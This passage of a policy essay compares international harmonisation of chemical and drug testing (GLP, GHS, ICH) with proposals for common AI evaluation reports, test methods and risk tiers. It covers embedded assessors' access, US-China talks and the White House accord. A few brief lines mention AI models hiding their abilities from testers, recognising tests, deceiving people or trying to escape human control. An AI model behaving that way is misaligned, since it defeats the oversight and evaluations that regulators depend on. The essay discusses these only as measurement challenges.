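| Who sends the assessors | A government authority | METR, by agreement with Anthropic | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve each person |
| Access | The laboratory, its procedures and its raw data | Employee-like, for six people | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests, and transcripts |
| Publication | The authority reports the laboratory's status to other countries | METR publishes. Anthropic has no veto but can redact | Transluce writes the report. OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
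| If the findings are bad | Authorities can reject the studies | Readers learn of it | Readers learn of it, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report |

OpenAI gives outside assessors narrower access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he used the phrase "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

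Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), restrict what it can publish from conversations. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

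More access has not always meant more public evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues had to rely on Anthropic's own written report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, but the redactions leave outside scientists and foreign regulators with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, but they still give regulators the full study report.

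The assessors' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has close social ties to AI companies, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses the social ties and shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff. The objection about authority seems the most serious. GLP can let companies test their own chemicals, a far greater conflict of interest than a friendship, because inspectors have legal powers and other countries can reject a study that breaks the rules.

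The assessors also do a different job from laboratory inspectors, who check whether a laboratory followed an agreed method. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues in a personal capacity that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. She would rather have assessors investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible. If she is right, the work of embedded assessors is closer to developing a test than to checking that a laboratory ran it correctly.

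### Reports first, then conduct, then pass marks

Reporting formats are the easiest part to standardise because companies and governments can agree on them without agreeing on which models are dangerous. A common report could include the version of the model tested, its tools and budget, the number of attempts, all failures and missing results, signs that the model recognised the test, and what the company redacted. Drug regulators similarly agreed on a common format for applications but still make their own decisions.

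In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse. It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A standard format would have shown every reader the missing answer, but it would not have fixed the small sample.

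Parts of a format already exist. METR now opens its reviews by stating what the company could redact and whether it did. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. One assessor can also apply the same approach to several companies, as METR did at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

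Rules for conducting tests could come next. Evaluators could fix the number of attempts in advance, keep complete logs, and let someone outside the team check the report against the logs. These rules resemble GLP requirements and would remain useful when the questions changed. CAISI's draft guide and the Inspect software already cover some of them, but inspectors are still lacking. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found most of them weaker on technical evaluation and verification than on institutions. Many would have to rely on foreign inspectors at first, as small countries already rely on foreign laboratories.

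Governments could adopt common methods for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, since success is easy to observe, if they gave each version of the tests an expiry date. Tests of whether a model would deceive people or resist control are not ready to become common methods.

Pass marks should come last, because an assessor and a company can disagree about whether a model has crossed a line even when they have the same evidence. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

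Governments could start accepting some foreign results before they agree on pass marks. If one country's institute showed, with complete logs, that a model could break into a well-defended network, the others could accept that finding without repeating the test. If the model failed to break in, they could accept the logs as evidence but still run their own tests before treating the model as safe, because a model can hide its abilities and may perform better with a better-equipped tester. Neither problem applies to a chemical's toxicity, so mutual acceptance of chemical data does not distinguish between positive and negative results in this way.

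## Whether governments and companies have reason to agree

Accepting a foreign test saves money only if somebody would otherwise repeat it. By the 1980s, chemical and drug companies were selling the same goods in many countries and paying to test or label them again for each market, so they wanted a single set of rules. The chemical negotiators could also build on the UN's transport rules, which already worked across borders.

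### What the GHS was worth to American workplaces

OSHA estimated the annual costs and benefits of the GHS when it wrote the system into the American workplace rule in 2012.

| Item | Estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of training, new labels and other changes | $201 million |
| Value of preventing 43 deaths and 585 injuries and illnesses | $250 million |
| Time saved by safety managers and logistics staff | $475 million |
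| Cheaper updates of labels and data sheets | $32 million |

The benefits exceed the cost by about $556 million a year. The rule covers more than five million workplaces, so the average cost is about $40 per workplace per year.

The agency that wanted the rule made these forecasts, and the largest benefit is hard to check. The agency assumed that people who store and handle chemicals work faster when every label and data sheet has the same layout. Without that benefit, the remaining benefits would exceed the cost by only $81 million.

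None of the items is a gain from trade, although trade was the usual argument for the GHS. OSHA estimated that most of the benefit went to people who use chemicals, not to the companies that export them.

### Whether AI developers have the same reasons

AI companies sell across borders even more easily than chemical companies do, since customers in Brazil and Germany can use the same model on the same servers. But repeated paperwork costs them relatively little. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules for the most advanced AI can focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies. He expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a model. A small paint exporter could not keep up with 100 sets of labelling rules, but OpenAI can cover California's law and the EU's code with one document.

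Delay could hurt AI companies more than paperwork would. Suppose ten governments each wanted 30 days with a new model before its release. If they tested it one after another, the release would be 300 days late, and the best models' time horizons would have grown almost sevenfold by then at the pace METR measured in November. If all ten tested at once, the delay would be 30 days. Companies would gain a lot from mutual acceptance of tests only if many governments began to require testing before release and did not coordinate.

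Companies that buy AI models are also in a similar position to the users who gained most from the GHS. A bank that buys models from three developers could compare them more easily if "High" meant the same thing in all three policies. But so far the developers have written the tiers, and they have less reason than their customers to make comparison easy.

Little is harmonised across AI rules. California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which Belfield described as an emerging standard in 2024, but the EU's threshold is ten times lower. New York copied California's figure without any international forum. Such copying is quick, and it works when one legislature has already drafted the rule.

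AI developers have another reason to agree, which chemical companies mostly lacked. A developer that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, but neither falls behind the other if both delay. Anthropic's current policy reflects this by committing to a delay in some situations, including when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures.

This is a reason to agree on legal consequences, which the GHS negotiators left out. A common definition of a dangerous cyber capability would not protect a cautious company from its rivals unless all of them also had to act when a model had that capability. Developers would therefore gain most from an agreement on legal consequences, which is also the kind that governments find hardest to reach.

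### Rivalry between the United States and China

A common scheme without China would leave out the developers of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Including China would require the US and Chinese governments to agree, and both regard AI as a contest.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on another round in November and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

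China and the United States do not yet use the same name for their AI talks. The Chinese foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). More seriously, neither government has publicly defined a reportable incident, named the channel's staff or explained what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

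A definition of a reportable incident would be a classification criterion with a cut-off. It would be a good first criterion to negotiate, because both governments want to avoid such a mistake and neither would have to restrict its own companies. They could start with a short list of events, such as a model breaking into another country's computers during a test, and leave grading models until later.

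US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to exchange norms with China for testing large models at the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The summit's public results fell short of this. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump told the other leaders he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Xi called for the US and China to coordinate on AI security risks, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

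Bessent later reported one agreement between the presidents, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This rule covers one use of AI, so neither country has to classify or test a model to follow it.

Bessent also said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In May he had said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead, and that the United States would write its own best practices and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). ICH guidelines spread in a similar way to countries that had no part in writing them. China is unlikely to accept this approach, since Xi wants shared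 rules and technical standards and presumably expects to help write them.

Chip controls strain relations between the US and China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after Trump and Xi met. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad.

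Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, to harmonise national rules for the most advanced AI and check that countries follow them. As an incentive, only countries with certified rules could import the best chips. A few governments could enforce this condition because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each kind of equipment that nuclear exporters control. The GHS never had an incentive this strong, which may be one reason more than 120 countries still do not have it in operation.

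The incentive works for China only if good safety rules would get it the chips. The United States limits China to its second tier of AI chips, the H200, because the two countries are rivals, and no Chinese safety law would change that. China has also ordered few H200s while it builds its own supply, according to Bessent. As that supply grows each year, American chips become a weaker incentive. Belfield's plan seems better suited to countries that import chips and cannot expect to make their own. He also assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on computing power, and acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for his proposals.

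Agreement on test methods is still possible. Qiao and colleagues, whose contributors include staff of Baidu, Huawei and the British Standards Institution, call for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable" evidence. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, they want developers to test models and set capability thresholds before release, an approach similar to the American companies' policies. Their report doesn't represent any government's position, but it suggests experts in both countries could work from a similar outline.

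The most useful tests are also the most sensitive because, for example, a detailed cyber test reveals which attacks a government worries about and how well models perform them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Exchanging reporting formats would meet that condition.

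### A small group or a UN body

Governments could start with a small group and admit others later, as the ICH did, or work through a United Nations body open to every country, as they did for the GHS. The two approaches differed less in practice, because in both cases a few countries with experienced laboratories wrote most of the text and the rest of the world received it later.

Several forums for AI already exist, and none has a mandate to write common tiers.

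| Forum | Who takes part | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The US government and six companies | First deadlines on 31 December. Voluntary |
| US access before release | The US government and developers | In use, but the terms are not public |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission and developers that sign | In use. Each developer writes its own tiers |
| Network of government institutes | Ten governments and blocs | Joint tests, but no duty to accept one another's results |
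| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Forty experts, and all UN members | The panel reviews evidence. The dialogue is due in New York in 2027 |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | An agreed incident channel with no public threshold |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord set no dates for its four commitments, and in early December the companies agreed on dates with a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of an independent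 board committee that reviews compliance.

As Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The six companies also write their own internal standards, which may all differ, so an auditor could pass two companies that hold their models to very different limits. The accord could still lead towards common tests if the auditors compare their methods, or if one firm audits several companies. But no other government is part of it, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

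The accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. But on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

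The US government has more influence through its access to models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government the most advanced models up to 30 days early. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request.

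A government that can hold back a model must have some idea of what makes one too dangerous to release. In early November the administration was still refusing to disclose information on the framework, according to The Information. Other countries therefore can't adopt the American criteria or compare them with their own. The GHS negotiators could compare existing systems because governments had published them.

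The EU's code is public and backed by the AI Act, which gave the European Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. But the code and the accord don't have the same signatories. Meta, for example, refused to sign the code in July 2025 but signed the accord 14 months later.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Its closest precedent is IARC, which grades the evidence on carcinogens and leaves the rules to governments. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The dialogue includes countries that belong to no smaller forum, but a yearly meeting of all UN members cannot settle technical details such as how many attempts a cyber test should allow.

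The network of institutes comes closest to the early ICH. It has few members, several with comparable technical ability, and it already works on test methods. But its members have not committed to using what they agree on, and companies have no formal role. China is not a member. The American institute might be able to join agreements on measurement even under an administration that opposes global regulation, because a common test does not oblige anyone to restrict a model.

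The most plausible sequence is therefore that the institutes agree on reporting formats and a few tests, governments use these in their own rules, and a UN body later offers them to everyone. Berman found that the early ICH sometimes harmed countries outside it. To avoid this, the institutes could admit observers from the start and publish their methods, except for dangerous test questions.

### How long the earlier agreements took

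The table compares the GHS with the main part of the ICH's latest revision of E6, its guideline on clinical trials.

| Stage | GHS | Revised E6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | June 1992 | November 2019 |
| Agreed text | December 2002 | January 2025 |
| In national or regional rules | EU December 2008, United States March 2012 | EU July 2025 |
| Fully applied | EU June 2015, United States June 2016 | |

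The GHS took more than ten years to write and another 12 or 13 to reach every company that the European and American rules cover. The ICH took more than five years to revise an existing guideline, even though that is easier than building a system. The EU then put the revision into effect within seven months, partly because this required no new legislation.

Revision is faster once a text exists, but the two-year GHS cycle is still long for AI. At the pace METR has measured, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in two years (2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100), from today's 27 hours to 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. The pace may not last, but even at a third of it, time horizons would become almost five times as long between editions.

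Domestic AI laws have moved faster than the GHS did. California's took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Most of the GHS delay came from negotiating among countries and then changing the law in each one, so a quicker technical committee would remove only part of it.

### Movable cut-offs and interim limits

One reply is to keep the classes fixed and let the cut-offs change. Cyberattacks and biological weapons will remain hazards whatever the next model can do. Governments could write the classes into law and put the cut-offs in an annex that a technical committee revises every few months. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can similarly tighten limits on substances the treaty already lists, and the change binds all of them about six months later without a new ratification.

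The committee would have to know why it was moving a cut-off. If most new models can break into a well-defended network, being common does not make them less dangerous, so the committee should add a higher category instead of raising the old cut-off. Raising the cut-off would be reasonable if defences improved so much that the same ability did less harm.

Cut-offs based on computing power are especially awkward to revise. Belfield reports that governments intended to raise them over time to keep covering only a few of the largest models. But if efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's worked example, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 9). The cut-off would then have to fall to keep covering the same abilities, but rise to keep covering the same number of companies. Legislators would have to choose between these aims before they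 could sensibly delegate the revisions.

Interim limits would help when a new hazard emerges between revisions. Drug regulators set their own interim limits for nitrosamines without waiting for the ICH. The limits differed slightly, but they were far better than having none for a decade.

For AI, governments could agree that any member's institute may provisionally place a model in a higher category if the institute has logs of a successful test or the developer cannot rule out the capability. OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from that kind of uncertainty about Astra to deciding it was Critical. The provisional category could lapse after, say, six months unless the other members confirmed it. Temporary limits tend to last if they have no expiry date, as the EU's higher nitrosamine limits for short treatments did.

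Frequent revision would also burden developers, who need to know the rules before they train a model, and governments with few experts, which could not review a new annex every few months. Changing the classes and test formats less often, while making quick provisional decisions about individual models, would put less strain on both.

### Whether a common scheme would weaken protection

Governments with different standards may agree on whatever the least demanding one accepts. The ICH agreement on nine-month dog studies is evidence for this, since it lowered the American standard from 12 months. The risk is greater for AI because the current US administration opposes global rules and most of the leading developers are American.

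The GHS negotiators' principle was not to reduce protection, and they kept to it largely by adding categories. The same method would work for some AI tiers. Suppose one government wants to regulate models that complete 16 steps of the simulated cyberattack and another only those that complete all 32. A single cut-off at 32 would weaken the first government's rules. With two categories, the first government could adopt both and the second could adopt only the higher one.

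Test conditions look more like the dog studies, because a test has only one token budget. But a laboratory that runs a test with 100 million tokens can also record how far the model had got after 10 million, so the stricter test gives both governments the figure they want. It costs more, but it uses no animals, and a developer that spends billions on a model can afford it.

It's harder to say what the principle would protect in AI. In 1992 the major chemical systems were laws, so negotiators could check whether a proposal reduced the protection those laws gave. Much of the protection against dangerous AI models comes from voluntary policies, which companies can rewrite. Anthropic, for example, removed the unfinished cyber category from its policy in February 2026. If the baseline were the policies in force on the day of signing, a company could weaken its policy beforehand, so negotiators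 would have to choose an earlier date and name the documents. In countries without any AI rules, even a very weak scheme would satisfy the principle.

A common minimum can also become a maximum in practice, because companies may object that a government seeking stricter rules is departing from the international standard, even where the agreement allows it. The GHS reduced this danger by leaving legal consequences to each country, and an AI agreement limited to criteria and test methods would leave governments the same freedom. But such an agreement would do little for a developer that wants its competitors to face the same delays. To impose those delays through the agreement, negotiators would have to settle on duties that the most reluctant government could accept.
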